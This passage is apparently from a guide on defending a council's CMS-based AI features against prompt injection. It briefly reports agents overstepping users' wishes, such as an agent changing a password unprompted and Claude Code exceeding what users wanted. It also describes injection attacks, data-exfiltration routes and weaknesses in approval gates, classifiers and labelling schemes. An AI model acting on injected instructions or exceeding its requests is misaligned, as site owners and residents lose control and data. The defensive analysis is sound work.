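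The Government Digital Service (GDS) eventually ran two public pilots of GOV.UK Chat. *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) reports that 10,136 people asked 23,838 questions on the web and 641 people asked 2,670 in the app. Accuracy rose from 76% in the earliest benchmark to 90%. Assessors counted an answer as accurate only if it met every requirement for published content, and many of the failures were incomplete answers. GDS scored answers automatically, but people also reviewed 1,084 pairs of questions and answers from the web pilot, about 1 in 22.

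The changes behind this improvement went well beyond filtering. The Government Digital Service's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) describes splitting pages at their headings, giving more weight to current and authoritative documents, and sorting questions by type before answering them. When the web pilot showed that ambiguous questions often went unanswered, GDS let the chatbot ask what the user meant. The underlying models also improved over the same period, so the accuracy figures don't show how much the guardrails contributed.

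Government Digital Service (GDS) staff counted 508 jailbreak attempts during the two pilots, and the guardrails blocked all of them. Attacks made up about 1 question in 52, compared with 1 in 1,000 in the council's filter example. If the attempts were independent and typical, zero successes in 508 would suggest a true success rate below about 0.6%. But if GDS counted only the questions its guardrails had flagged, any jailbreak they missed would be absent from both the successes and the total.

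The result also comes from a safer kind of feature than the council's agent. Government staff write the pages that GOV.UK Chat reads, so a stranger can't plant instructions in a comment. The chatbot in the pilots answered questions and had no tools for changing pages, so a successful jailbreak would mostly have embarrassed the government. GDS is experimenting with agents that act for users, and those would need new tests.

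GDS also found that safety checks limit later changes to the design. Answers took 10.7 seconds on average, and users liked seeing the start of an answer sooner, but showing text as it arrives would require substantial work on the guardrails.

### A test plan for the council

The council can't recruit 10,000 testers, but it can open the chatbot in the same order, first to staff, then to a few dozen residents, and finally to everyone. It should run the attack tests on a copy of the site that has no real personal data and uses a separate AI key with a spending limit.

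| Test | Material | What counts as a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Permissions | Questions about every kind of restricted page, from an anonymous session and the lowest staff role | Restricted text in the model's context |
| Ordinary use | 300 real questions with approved answers | A wrong, missing or blocked answer |
| Unusual use | 100 honest questions in other languages, about long documents, scams, medicine and elections | A wrong answer, or a refusal that doesn't direct the resident to help |
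| Attack | A tester who knows the guardrails and has 200 attempts at each goal | One success |

For the permission test, staff can put a different invented phrase, such as "cobalt heron 41", into each draft and private page on the copy. Code can then search the context for those phrases, so no person or model has to judge the result. Searching only the replies would miss cases where the model paraphrased the draft on parking charges but left out the phrase. Because ordinary code enforces permissions, the council should accept no failures in this test.

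The attack test needs a specific goal for each feature. The tester might try to make the visitor chatbot reveal one of the invented phrases, the comment summariser write a summary that makes the editor's browser contact an outside server, and the agent change a page that the clerk never mentioned. The tester should also try uploaded files and any other way text gets in, since TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* recommends testing connectors, retrieval and uploads as well as the model.

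If the chatbot answers 270 of the 300 ordinary questions correctly, its true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 87% to 93%, so a fall from 90% to 88% after an update may be due to chance. Staff can learn more by looking at which answers changed. The chatbot may also answer the same question correctly on one run and incorrectly on the next. To have a 95% chance of seeing a fault that occurs on 1 run in 20, the council would have to run the question 59 times. Doing this for the 20 questions where a mistake would do the most harm would take 1,180 calls.

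Government Digital Service staff avoid fixes for particular questions, because each improvement has to work across hundreds of thousands of pages. The council's staff will be tempted to make such fixes by adding a line to the chatbot's instructions for each question it fails. The council could set aside 100 of its 300 questions and never use them to adjust the instructions. If the chatbot improves on the other 200 but not on these, the changes help only with the questions used to make them.

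The council should repeat the automated tests whenever it changes the model, the instructions or a plugin. It should also run them monthly, because a provider may alter a model without changing its name. A new round of attacks by human testers is worthwhile when a feature gains a tool or starts to read a new kind of text, such as comments. The council should add any successful attack to the automated tests and store it where only the testers can read it. Passing these tests shows that the site still resists the old attacks, but testers also need to try new ones.

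### Logs of what the feature read, called and blocked

Tests cover what somebody thought to try, and logs show what happened afterwards. David C recommends recording enough to identify suspicious activity, potentially including the model's full input and output and every tool call. He points out that attackers usually have to refine an attack, so failed tool calls may reveal one at an early stage. TechRepublic adds the outcome of each permission check and the resources that the agent opened. For one request to the council's page-editing agent, a useful record might look like this:

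| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Versions | The model, the instructions and the plugins in use |
| Request | A clerk asked the agent to correct Sunday opening hours |
| Read | The recycling page, revision 418, and three comments |
| Called | Load page, change opening hours, change bank details |
| Blocked | Change bank details: the agent's account has no permission |

A request about opening hours doesn't require a change to bank details, so the last entry is a much better sign of an attack than a classifier's rating of a comment. Staff can check the three comments for the one containing the injection, then search the log for other requests that read it. The log has to keep the text of each comment, or a permanent copy of the version that was read, because the attacker may edit or delete the comment afterward.

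The log also has to include requests that no guardrail stopped. If it records only blocked requests, the guardrails will appear to stop every attack, however many get through. Reading a random sample of ordinary conversations each month will reveal wrong answers but rarely attacks. If 1 request in 1,000 is an attack, a sample of 200 requests has less than a 20% chance of including any.

A full log, like a saved chat, can contain passages from confidential pages, so the council could delete the full text after 30 days unless it is needed for an investigation. It could keep the identifiers, versions and permission results for longer. Until the full text is deleted, the log needs permissions at least as strict as those of the most confidential page any feature has read.

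## Designs that limit the harm of a missed attack

Since adaptive attacks have beaten most published defences, the council should assume that a stranger's comment will someday get past the filters and mislead the model. The harm it does will then depend on what the feature can read and do.

### Private data, untrusted text and a way out

An attacker can steal private text through an AI feature only if the feature reads something the attacker wrote, has access to the private text, and can send it somewhere the attacker can see. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, the developer Simon Willison (2025) advises people who connect their own tools to an agent never to combine all three. He lists more than a dozen products in which researchers had found such leaks, including ChatGPT, Slack and several from Google. The vendors usually fixed the leaks by blocking the route the data took out, not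 by stopping the model from following injected instructions.

The three capabilities can come together by accident. GitHub's MCP server had all three in one tool, because it could read public reports written by strangers, open private code and publish changes. If the council's agent can already read comments and drafts, a new plugin with an email tool may add the third capability, a way to send data out. The council should repeat the check whenever a feature gains a tool.

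Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) extends the idea to attacks that do damage without stealing anything. It allows an agent at most two of these properties in one session:

- it processes untrustworthy input
- it has access to private data or sensitive systems
- it changes something or communicates with the outside.

An agent that needs all three properties should run under supervision, usually with a person approving its actions. An agent may also swap one property for another partway through a session. For example, the council's agent could read comments first, then lose its saving and sending tools before it opens a draft.

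### The council's three features

| Feature | Untrusted text | Private data | Way out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visitor chatbot | Visitors' questions, and any indexed comments | None, if its index holds only public pages | The reply itself |
| Comment summariser | Comments | None, if it receives only published comments | Images and links in the summary, unless the site removes them |
| Page-editing agent | Comments on the pages it opens | Drafts and staff-only pages | Text it saves to a public page |

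The chatbot is acceptable only because it has a separate public index. If the index included drafts, a visitor could type the attack and read the stolen text in the reply, so removing images and links wouldn't help. The summariser is also acceptable, as long as the site filters the summary before the editor's browser displays it.

The page-editing agent has all three properties: it reads comments, can open drafts and staff-only pages, and can change public pages. A comment could tell it to copy next year's parking charges from a draft into a public page. The clerk is allowed to read the draft and edit the page, so checking the clerk's permissions would not stop the agent. The council could remove one of the properties by having the loading tool leave out comments, barring the agent's account from drafts and staff-only pages, or letting the agent save only unpublished changes.

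Barring the agent from private pages satisfies Willison's rule, because the agent then has no private data to leak. But a comment could still make it mark the recycling centre as closed. Under Meta's rule, the result depends on whether the council counts its live website as a sensitive system. It should, since residents act on what they read there.

Meta applies its rule to one session at a time, but a CMS keeps text between sessions. Suppose an editor saves the summariser's output on a staff-only page, and a second agent loads it the next day. This agent is allowed to open drafts and send email because it reads only staff pages. Each feature has only two of the properties, yet a commenter's instructions have reached an agent that can read private data and email it to outsiders. The site would have to treat the summary as untrusted for as long as it exists.

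### Fixed actions

Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, doubt that an agent built for arbitrary tasks can be reliably safe with current models. They instead describe six designs for agents with narrower jobs. In each design, untrusted text that the agent has read must be unable to trigger a harmful action.

The simplest design gives the model a fixed list of actions. The council's chatbot might be able to show a collection day, link to the bulky waste form, open a report of a missed bin or give the switchboard number. When a resident asks who can take away an old sofa, the model returns the matching action's number on the list. The site's code then runs the action and shows the result to the resident without sending it back to the model.

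A comment can't affect this chatbot, because the model never reads comments. A visitor who types an injection can at most make the model choose a different action from the list, so the design is safe if every action is safe for anyone to run. The drawback is that a developer has to foresee which services residents will ask about. The chatbot can recognize many ways to ask about a sofa, but it can't answer a question about a service that isn't on the list.

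A less restrictive version lets the model write an answer. The model turns the visitor's question into a search, the site deletes the question from the context, and the model then summarises the page it found. A visitor can't easily dictate the wording of the summary, but the summary also can't respond to details in the question.

### A plan made before the agent reads anything

An agent can also choose all its actions before it opens a page. Suppose the clerk asks it to change the recycling centre's Sunday hours to "10 to 4" wherever they appear. The model receives only this request and writes a plan to search for pages about the centre and run the opening-hours tool on each one with the value "10 to 4". The site's code then carries out the plan.

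A comment that tells the agent to change the bank details for parking fines now fails, because the plan has no such step. A comment claiming that the centre is closed on Sundays fails too, because the new hours came from the clerk. The three-permission rule couldn't stop the second attack.

The protection is weaker if the plan fixes the tools but not their inputs. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues give the example of an assistant that may only find and move files. An injection in a file could still get the assistant to find confidential files and move them to a public folder.

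Some inputs can't be known in advance. If the clerk asks the agent to update the hours "to match the site manager's latest email", the new value has to come from the email, and anyone who can forge or alter it can choose the hours. The problem is worse if the clerk asks the agent to do whatever the email requests, because then the plan can't list the actions either.

### A reading model without tools

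In *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, Willison (2023) proposed dividing the work between two models. A planning model receives the user's request and can use tools, but never sees untrusted text. A reading model, which has no tools, processes that text. Ordinary code passes along the reading model's results under names such as "$summary", which the planning model can use without seeing what they stand for.

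Suppose a parking officer asks the agent to send next year's draft charges to the consultant named in Monday's meeting notes. The planning model arranges four steps:

1. Load the meeting notes.
2. Have the reading model find the consultant's address and store it as "$address".
3. Load the draft.
4. Email the draft to "$address".

An injection that an outside contractor adds to the notes can't create a fifth step, but it can make the reading model return the contractor's own address in step 2. The site then carries out the officer's plan and emails the draft to the wrong person.

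For some tasks, the site can avoid this by running the reading model separately on each piece of text and allowing only simple results. The comment summariser could read 60 comments one at a time and choose a topic for each from a list such as "opening hours", "charges" and "staff". Code would then count the choices and write "23 of 60 comments concern opening hours". An injection could make the model choose the wrong topic for its own comment, as a misleading comment could, but it couldn't change how the model read the other 59. The editor would lose the prose summary and any point that didn't fit the prepared topics.

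### Replies limited to set values

The council could use the same restriction to check comments before publication. The model receives one comment and may answer only "publish", "hold" or "spam". Code treats any other answer as "hold". Some AI providers can also enforce the list as the model writes, by excluding every token that doesn't fit.

If a spammer's comment contains an injection that makes the model answer "publish", one piece of spam appears on the site until someone removes it. The comment can't change a page, put a script in the reply or attach a confidential document, because the reply can only be one permitted word. It also can't affect other comments, as long as the site checks each one separately. If the model received 60 comments at once and returned 60 answers, one comment could influence them all.

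The checker shouldn't have access to drafts either. It should see only the comment, because even a one-word reply can reveal something about a draft. An outsider can see whether a comment appears but can't distinguish "hold" from "spam", so each comment reveals at most one yes-or-no answer, or one bit. If the draft were in the context and the model followed every injection perfectly, an attacker could identify one of 64 possible parking charges with six comments, since 2⁶ = 64. Copying out a 2,000-character draft would take roughly 9,500 comments, since each character has 27 possible values (letters and spaces) and so needs log₂ 27, or about 4.75 bits.

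When the model gives moderators a reason for its decision, having it choose from a fixed list, such as "abuse" or "advertising", would be safer than letting it write an explanation. An injection could use a free-text field to mislead the moderators or show them a link.

### CaMeL

Limited replies wouldn't have protected the parking officer's draft, because the reading model has to return an email address and any address has the right form. CaMeL, a system from Google DeepMind, addresses this problem by tracking where each value came from. Willison (2025) explains in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* that CaMeL's designers had identified the flaw in his two-model design.

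In CaMeL, the planning model writes its plan as a short program in a restricted form of Python, a common programming language. An interpreter, which is ordinary code, runs the program line by line. It attaches labels to every value, recording its source and who may read it. When the program derives one value from another, the new value inherits the labels. For the officer's request, the labels might look like this:

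| Value | Where it came from | Who may read it |
|---|---|---|
| Meeting notes | Staff and an outside contractor | Staff |
| Consultant's address | The meeting notes | Staff |
| Draft charges | The parking team | The parking team and editors |

Before running a tool, the interpreter compares the labels with a policy. The council's policy might allow the agent to email a draft only to an address that the officer typed or that is in the staff directory. Here the address came from the meeting notes, so the interpreter stops and prompts the officer. This check doesn't depend on recognizing the injection or on whether the address looks suspicious.

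The interpreter would also stop if the address were the consultant's real one, because the label records only where the address came from. The more often this happens, the more likely the officer is to approve requests without reading them. The CaMeL paper acknowledges this risk and the work of writing and maintaining policies. The WordPress plugin with 153 abilities, for example, would need a rule for every ability that changes or sends something.

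Dividing the work also helps protect privacy, because the planning model never receives the notes or the draft. The council could use a commercial provider for planning and run a smaller reading model on its own computers, so that confidential text stays there.

### FIDES

Microsoft's FIDES also labels data, but its planning model chooses one step at a time instead of writing a whole program first. FIDES gives each piece of data a confidentiality label, which records who may read it, and an integrity label, which records whether it is trusted (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025, *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*).

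Simple rules determine the labels of combined data. If the parking team and editors may read one document, and lawyers and editors may read another, only editors may read a summary of both. If either document is untrusted, so is the summary. The site's code then applies two policies:

- The agent may take an action with consequences only if no untrusted text could have influenced the choice.
- The agent may send data only if every recipient is allowed to read it.

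The first policy stops a comment from making the agent change the bank details. The second stops a comment from making the agent copy the draft charges into a public page, because some of the page's readers are not allowed to read the draft.

The first policy would also block most useful work if applied to a basic agent. Once the agent read one comment, the whole conversation would become untrusted, and the agent couldn't save anything. FIDES therefore stores untrusted text under a name and shows the planning model only the name. The conversation stays trusted, and the agent can still pass the stored text to another tool.

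When the next step depends on what the text contains, FIDES can send a reading model a question with a limited set of answers. Suppose the clerk asks the agent to add a page to the repair list if any comment on it reports a broken link. The reading model answers "yes" or "no", and FIDES labels the answer as untrusted but containing only one bit. The council's policy can allow such an answer to trigger the addition. An injection could then cause an unnecessary repair check, but couldn't make the agent do anything else.

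### How much work the agent still completes

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 ordinary tasks in simulated office, travel, banking and chat software. The table shows the share of tasks that each agent, running on OpenAI's GPT-4o, completed when nobody attacked it. The averages are calculated from the four rows above them.

| Setting | Basic agent, no policies | Basic agent, with policies | FIDES, with policies |
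|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Chat (Slack) | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |
| Average | 84.3% | 41.9% | 50.0% |

Under attack, the basic agent without policies followed 152 injections. The researchers found no successful attacks on either agent with policies. The benchmark had recorded three successes against FIDES, but the researchers rejected these after checking them by hand.

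The researchers emphasize that FIDES completed 8 percentage points more tasks than the basic agent under the same policies, and 16 points more with OpenAI's o1, a model better at reasoning. A comparison with the unprotected agent is more useful to a site owner deciding whether to add the protection. With GPT-4o, FIDES completed 34 points fewer tasks than that agent.

The test also made labelling easier than it would be on a real site. The researchers marked a field as untrusted if at least one of the benchmark's attacks used it. The council can't know in advance which fields an attacker will use, so it would have to mark more of them, and the agent would probably complete fewer tasks. The tested version left out the limited answers, so the results don't show how much those answers would help.

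Many failures were deliberate refusals. Several banking tasks asked the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which is also what a prompt injection tries to make it do. In the banking and chat settings, about 43% of tasks required the agent to choose actions based on what it had read, compared with 5% in office work. A council can expect a similar division, with these designs well suited to changing opening hours to those a clerk has typed, but not to working through an inbox of change requests.

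### Agents that pass work to other agents

A newer version of CaMeL addresses systems in which one agent gives tasks to others. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) show in *Can CaMeLs Talk?* that protecting each agent separately isn't enough. They built a system in which one agent read a database of job applicants, another sent messages, and a third coordinated them. CaMeL protected all three. The user asked the system to send a colleague a summary of the applicants on Slack.

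An injection in the database had no effect on the first two agents, because CaMeL treated it as data. But the text lost its untrusted label when the coordinating agent put the summary into its request to the messaging agent, which treated the whole request as its user's instructions. The messaging agent followed the injection and also emailed the applicants' details to an outside address.

The same thing could happen if a clerk's AI program reads a comment and includes its text in a request to an agent on the council's site. The researchers' solution, multi-CaMeL, splits every request into two parts. The first holds the instructions, which must not depend on any tool's output. The second holds the data and its labels, which the receiving agent's planning model can't see.

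Peters-Gill and colleagues tested five models with 949 attacks on each. On average, 12.9% of attacks succeeded without protection, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent and none with multi-CaMeL. Without protection, the success rate varied widely between models, from 36.1% against GPT-4.1, an older model, to 1.5% against Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and zero against OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

In a separate test of 112 professional tasks, CaMeL reduced the share that agents completed by 21.6 percentage points on average, and multi-CaMeL reduced it by a further 3.2. For Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, the total loss was about 14 points. More capable models therefore seem to lose less, but 14 points is still a lot to lose to stop attacks that hardly ever worked on them. The argument for using CaMeL with these models depends on their facing stronger attacks than those in the benchmark. The researchers warn that GPT-5.5's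 perfect score doesn't show that it would resist adaptive attacks.

The researchers also set no policies on what data each tool could send, so the results measure only protection against new actions. An injection could still have changed an address or a message within the plan. With such policies, the agents would probably have completed fewer tasks. One of the researchers also worked on the original CaMeL.

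### Gaps in the labels

Labels can spread too far. If an agent reads ten comments and one of them is relevant, a cautious system treats everything that follows as influenced by all ten. *Ghost in the Agent* (2026) reports that FIDES raised false alarms in 94 of 140 cases where untrusted text had no influence on the agent's action. The paper's own system, NeuroTaint, raised one. That comparison comes from a competitor, but the problem follows from FIDES's design, because code can't determine which parts of the context a model used.

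Some newer systems therefore track influence more selectively. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of such methods, describes one that checks whether untrusted sources influenced the inputs of sensitive tools. Costa and colleagues warn that labels may lose their guarantee if they depend on a model's estimate, because the estimate can be wrong in the attacker's favour.

Labels can also miss information. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) points out that CaMeL doesn't label a change in a part of the program that never runs. Suppose a program sets a public notice to "no change" and replaces it with "charges will rise" only if the confidential draft contains an increase. Otherwise, the replacement never runs and the notice never receives the draft's label, even though "no change" reveals that the draft contains no increase. FIDES has a similar limit because an attacker may be able to infer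 private facts from which tools the agent runs. Costa and colleagues accept this because preventing it would block too many useful actions.

*Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) criticizes the choice of Python, because some of its features make it hard to predict where data can flow. It recommends a simpler language designed for security. The trade-off is that models have had far more practice writing Python.

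Both systems also need correct labels to start with, and a resident's letter that an editor pasted into a page would count as trusted.

Even with correct labels, an agent can do something wrong that the policy permits. In one FIDES test, which involved no attacker, the user asked the agent to change a password if it found a suspicious payment. FIDES hid the payment descriptions because they were untrusted. The agent guessed that a payment was suspicious because it was large, and changed the password without reading the description.

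### What a WordPress or Drupal site can use

CaMeL and FIDES are research systems, and a council would need custom code to connect either one to its site. The standard parts of WordPress's Abilities API, for example, don't record who wrote the text that a tool returns. The simpler designs need much less work.

A short list of allowed actions is the easiest design to set up. In WordPress, the developer can register narrow abilities, such as the one for opening hours, and keep broader ones private. In Drupal, an administrator can give the agent only a few tools. This limits what the agent can do, but it still reads the results of its actions and chooses what to do next. To stop injections in those results from influencing it, the developer has to write a feature that calls the model once to choose an action, then shows the action's result directly to the user.

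A developer can set up a reading model without tools by offering it none in the request, and a comment summariser can work this way. WordPress's Comment Moderation is close to the comment checker, since it can hold a comment for review. In Drupal, an automator could fill a field with "publish", "hold" or "spam" when someone posts a comment. In both systems, the developer should confirm that code rejects any other value and that the model receives one comment at a time.

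Labels and planning before reading both require custom code in either system. A developer could build a crude version of labels in WordPress 7.1 with the hook that runs after the permission callback. The site would set a flag when an agent loads a page with comments, then refuse all edits and emails for the rest of that session. This design resembles the basic agent with policies, which completed half as many tasks as the unprotected one. If the loading tool left out comments unless the clerk asked for them, the site would set the flag much less often.

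## Human approval before changes go live

Long before they had AI features, content management systems could catch mistakes by having one person write a draft and another publish it. If the council's page-editing agent can save drafts but can't publish them, a comment that misleads the agent can't change a public page until an editor accepts the change. The agent can still read comments and finish its work, which it couldn't do if the site refused all its edits after it read a comment. But the protection depends on the editor noticing what is wrong.

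### Drafts beside a live page

Drupal's Content Moderation module keeps the published version of a page live while somebody works on a newer draft. In Drupal's example set-up, authors can create and edit pages but can save them only as drafts, and editors can publish them. Drupal's *Workflows overview* explains how to add a state such as "Review" between draft and published. Administrators choose which roles can move a page from one state to another, so the council could give the agent's account an author's permissions.

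Permissions have to prevent the AI from publishing without approval, because a tool that saves drafts by default may also accept "published" as an input, and a model told to always ask first may not ask. In *AI Assists, Humans Decide*, Kakanat and Nagy (2026) describe a content checker that their team built at a European Commission hackathon. A person must approve every change, and ordinary code outside the AI layer enforces this.

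One wrong setting in Drupal can take a page offline. Each state has a "default revision" option, which makes Drupal load a version in that state when somebody opens the page. If the council turned this on for its unpublished "Review" state, sending a correction for review would replace the live page with a version that visitors can't see. Lullabot's *The Basics of Drupal Revisions and Content Moderation* advises against using this option with an unpublished state in most cases.

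WordPress's roles fit less well. According to PublishPress, a contributor can submit a post for review but can't edit it once it is published. An agent with that role could draft a news post about the recycling centre but couldn't propose a correction to a published one. If it had the right to edit published content, it could change the live version directly. A WordPress site therefore needs a plugin or custom code that stores proposed edits separately.

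### One correction, from request to publication

Suppose a clerk asks the agent to change the recycling centre's Sunday hours to "10 to 4". The live page is revision 418.

1. The agent loads revision 418 and its comments, then saves a changed copy as revision 419, a draft.
2. The site's code notifies an editor. Visitors still see revision 418.
3. The editor compares the two revisions. The hours are right, but the link for van permits now leads to another website, because a comment told the agent to change it.
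4. The editor restores the link, keeps the new hours and publishes the page.
5. If someone finds another mistake later, an editor can go back to revision 418.

Drupal's "Latest version" tab shows the draft but doesn't mark what has changed. The council would need an add-on that marks changes, because the altered link still has the same text, and an editor who only reads the draft wouldn't see the difference.

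Reverting to an earlier version restores the whole page, so it discards any correction a colleague has made since. It also doesn't help a resident who has already entered card details on the wrong website.

Drupal moderates each translation separately, so when the editor publishes the English correction, the Polish page still shows the old hours. If the agent has also drafted the Polish correction, someone who reads Polish has to check it.

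### Harm that needs no publication

An agent can disclose private text while still preparing a draft, by sending an email or requesting an address on an attacker's server. Software around the agent can also have flaws that don't depend on anything being published. In February 2026, the Drupal Security Team's *Drupal Canvas* (2026) reported an information disclosure and server-side request forgery flaw in Canvas AI, which is an optional part of the Canvas visual page builder and is off by default. In server-side request forgery, an attacker makes a website's server send requests of the attacker's choosing.

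A draft may not be private either. The Drupal Security Team reported in a January advisory that Canvas didn't sufficiently check who could open unpublished pages. If an injection had made the agent copy the staff-only legal advice into a draft on such a site, an outsider might have read it before any editor did. A script in the draft can also run when the editor opens the preview, unless the site filters it out.

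Many actions have no draft stage. At a European Commission (2025) session on Drupal, presenters showed an agent that found articles and published or unpublished them, and another that built a form from a picture. Content Moderation handles pages and similar content, so it wouldn't hold a new user account or a changed email setting for approval. It may not cover some page content either. yautja_cetanu noted in *Create a starting point for AI Content Moderation* that Canvas didn't support Drupal's standard revisions at the time. The council should check that each type of content the agent can edit produces a draft.

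### The FlowDrop and Canvas advisories

FlowDrop is a Drupal module for building workflows that can call a language model and pause for a person's approval. According to Drupal, 548 sites report using it. On 1 July 2026, the Drupal Security Team published four advisories, two about FlowDrop and two about Canvas, and only one of them concerns an approval gate.

| Advisory | Where the flaw was | Which check was missing or insufficient | What it concerns |
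|---|---|---|---|
| SA-CONTRIB-2026-065 | Images uploaded to Canvas's AI chat | Validation of the file | Uploads |
| SA-CONTRIB-2026-066 | Images uploaded to Canvas | Whether the file's type was really an image type | Uploads |
| SA-CONTRIB-2026-067 | FlowDrop's chat sessions | Whether the user may run the workflow | Automated steps |
| SA-CONTRIB-2026-068 | FlowDrop's pause for approval | Whether approval is needed again when the workflow repeats | Approval gate |

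The Drupal Security Team's *FlowDrop* (2026) describes a flaw in which FlowDrop didn't sufficiently re-evaluate the approval gate when a workflow ran through its steps more than once. If a workflow with this kind of flaw corrected twelve pages in a loop and was meant to require approval for each one, an editor might approve the first page and the workflow might then change the other eleven without approval. An attacker needed permission to create, edit or administer workflows, which limits the danger from outsiders, but a loop that a colleague built in good faith could presumably have had the same problem.

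The Drupal Security Team's other FlowDrop advisory concerns users who had permission to view any session but could also start workflows, which cost money and could trigger tools, or send messages into someone else's session. Version 1.6.0 fixes both flaws and requires a separate permission to run a session's workflow.

Both Canvas flaws could lead to cross-site scripting. One advisory from the Drupal Security Team covers images that users upload to the AI chat. The other covers a check that looked only at a file's extension, so a file called "map.jpg" could contain something other than an image. The team rated the FlowDrop flaws 12 out of 25 and the Canvas flaws 11, and classed exploitation of all four as theoretical.

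In August, FlowDrop's developers added another approval gate, for steps with side effects such as changing a page. Version 2.1.0 ties each approval to the exact inputs of one action and allows it to be used only once. Version 2.2.0 followed about four hours later and, according to The Drop Times' *FlowDrop 2.2 Moves Execution Confirmation Into Site Governance*, fixed a timing fault that could let one approval authorise two simultaneous actions. An administrator now sets which steps need approval. The model can trigger an approval request for other steps but can't waive a required approval. Unanswered requests expire after 72 hours by default.

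Installing these versions doesn't add approval to existing workflows, because the developers didn't want the update to interrupt working sites. The site owner has to find the steps that run unattended and turn on approval for them.

The owner also has to decide who may respond to approval requests. FlowDrop's *Human-in-the-Loop Workflows* lists one permission for responding to one's own requests and another for responding to anyone's. If the clerk who started the agent can approve its work, the change can go live without a second person seeing it.

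### How carefully people check requests

The best available numbers come from programming. Users of Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, accept 97% of its permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic's earlier *How we built Claude Code auto mode* put the share at 93%. Neither figure proves that users are careless, because most requests are probably harmless and users are right to accept them.

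In a controlled study, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding task in a test environment. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. About 17% refused when the request appeared early in a session, compared with about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

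Anthropic's automated check, a classifier that reviews each action in place of the user, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). The testers refused only 6 commands that the classifier allowed, so adding their review would have raised the total only slightly, to 943 (89.6%).

Anthropic published these results to explain why it was making the classifier the default, so it had a stake in the comparison. The testers also had no project of their own to protect. They knew someone was evaluating them, but not on what.

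An editor at the council would probably do better in some respects. Reviewing drafts is the editor's job, whereas a permission request interrupts a programmer who is doing something else. The editor also knows the pages and answers for mistakes. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans the tool presents for approval, which suggests people examine a complete proposal more closely than a single command. But they may reject a plan because they dislike the approach, so the figure doesn't measure how often they notice danger.

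In other respects the editor's task is harder. The planted commands were clearly dangerous, while an altered link may differ from the real one by a single letter. The decline over a long session is the finding most likely to apply to editors, because an editor checking the fortieth correction of opening hours has already seen 39 harmless ones.

Adding a second reviewer would still let most harmful changes through. If two editors each independently caught 13.6% of harmful changes, together they would catch 1 − 0.864², or about 25%. In practice, they may catch fewer because each relies on the other.

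The council can measure its own editors in the same way, by planting 20 harmless but wrong changes among real drafts over a few months. The site's code should block these changes from going live even if an editor approves them. If editors catch 15, their true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 53% to 89%. This estimate is rough, but it is based on the council's own editors and pages.

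### Which actions need approval

Suppose the clerk's correction affects twelve pages. If the agent needs approval for every step, it makes 37 requests: one to search, and three for each page to load it, save a draft and publish. Two such tasks in a morning would produce 74 requests, and the testers caught only about 5% of dangerous commands after 50. If only publishing needs approval, the editor gets twelve requests per task, each with a change to review.

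One advantage of approving every step is that a person might notice the agent opening a page unrelated to the task. But permissions and a record of what the agent read control this more reliably than asking a person to approve every step.

Anthropic divides actions in a similar way. Claude Code's automatic mode lets through tools that can't change anything, as well as edits inside the current project, which the user can review and reverse later. Everything else goes to the classifier. A council could use these rules:

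| Action | Rule |
|---|---|
| Search and load pages that the agent's task requires | No approval |
| Save a draft | No approval |
| Publish or unpublish a page | An editor approves |
| Send an email or delete something permanently | A person approves each time |
| Do something the clerk's request didn't mention | Stop and ask |
| Change users, permissions or site settings | No tool, so staff do it by hand |

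The first rule is safe only if the agent has no way to send out what it reads.

WordPress.com, a hosting service, is more cautious with its agents. According to CMSWire, users must approve every change, and new posts start as drafts. Deleted pages stay in the trash for 30 days, while permanently deleting a category or tag requires a second confirmation. The second confirmation makes sense because such deletions are rare and can't be undone, but asking for approval before every draft takes users' attention for work they will have to read again before publishing.

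Code can easily detect a request to publish or delete, but detecting an action that goes beyond the task takes judgement. Anthropic's classifier for detecting such actions missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude Code had gone further than its user wanted. With so few cases, the true share could plausibly be between 9% and 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the action as dangerous but wrongly treated it as approved by the user. A clerk's request to "tidy up the recycling pages" could lead to the same mistake, because it is unclear whether it includes deleting old pages. Anthropic doesn't recommend the classifier as a replacement for careful human review where the stakes are high.

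### What the reviewer has to see

Drupal's AI project plans a single review screen for its agents' edits. yautja_cetanu proposes that it show the old and new text, which agent made the change and a short explanation from the model. Editors could accept or reject each edit, ask for another attempt or accept a group of edits at once, and the site would record who accepted what.

The agent's explanation is the least reliable item on that list. If a comment has misled the agent, the agent's summary may read "Corrected Sunday hours" and leave out the link. The Next Web (2026) reports that the WordPress.com agent describes its plan and asks for confirmation, so the same risk applies there. Anthropic removes the agent's own messages before its classifier judges an action, so that they can't lead the classifier to approve a bad one. A human reviewer should likewise see the change itself, displayed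 by ordinary code, before reading the agent's explanation.

The comparison has to include text that doesn't appear on the finished page. A European Commission (2026) session described an agent that improves images' alternative text, which screen readers read aloud, and saves the result as a draft. An editor who looks only at the preview won't see that text. Page descriptions for search engines and the addresses behind links are just as easy to miss. Code can list every changed address and highlight any website the council has never linked to.

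The editor also needs the clerk's original request and a list of the pages and comments the agent read. Without the request, the editor can tell that "10 to 4" is plausible but not whether it is correct. The review is much easier if the tool can change only the opening hours, because there are no other fields to check.

Accepting changes as a group is quick, but an editor can miss one bad draft among eleven correct ones. The council could allow group approval only when code confirms that all twelve drafts make the same change to the same field. A model's assessment is a weaker reason to shorten the review. Drupal's *Recipe*, a proposal for checking content with AI, includes a "Pre-Published" state for pages that a model has rated ready for an editor to publish. This label could encourage editors to check less carefully, even though an injection in the page may have influenced the rating.

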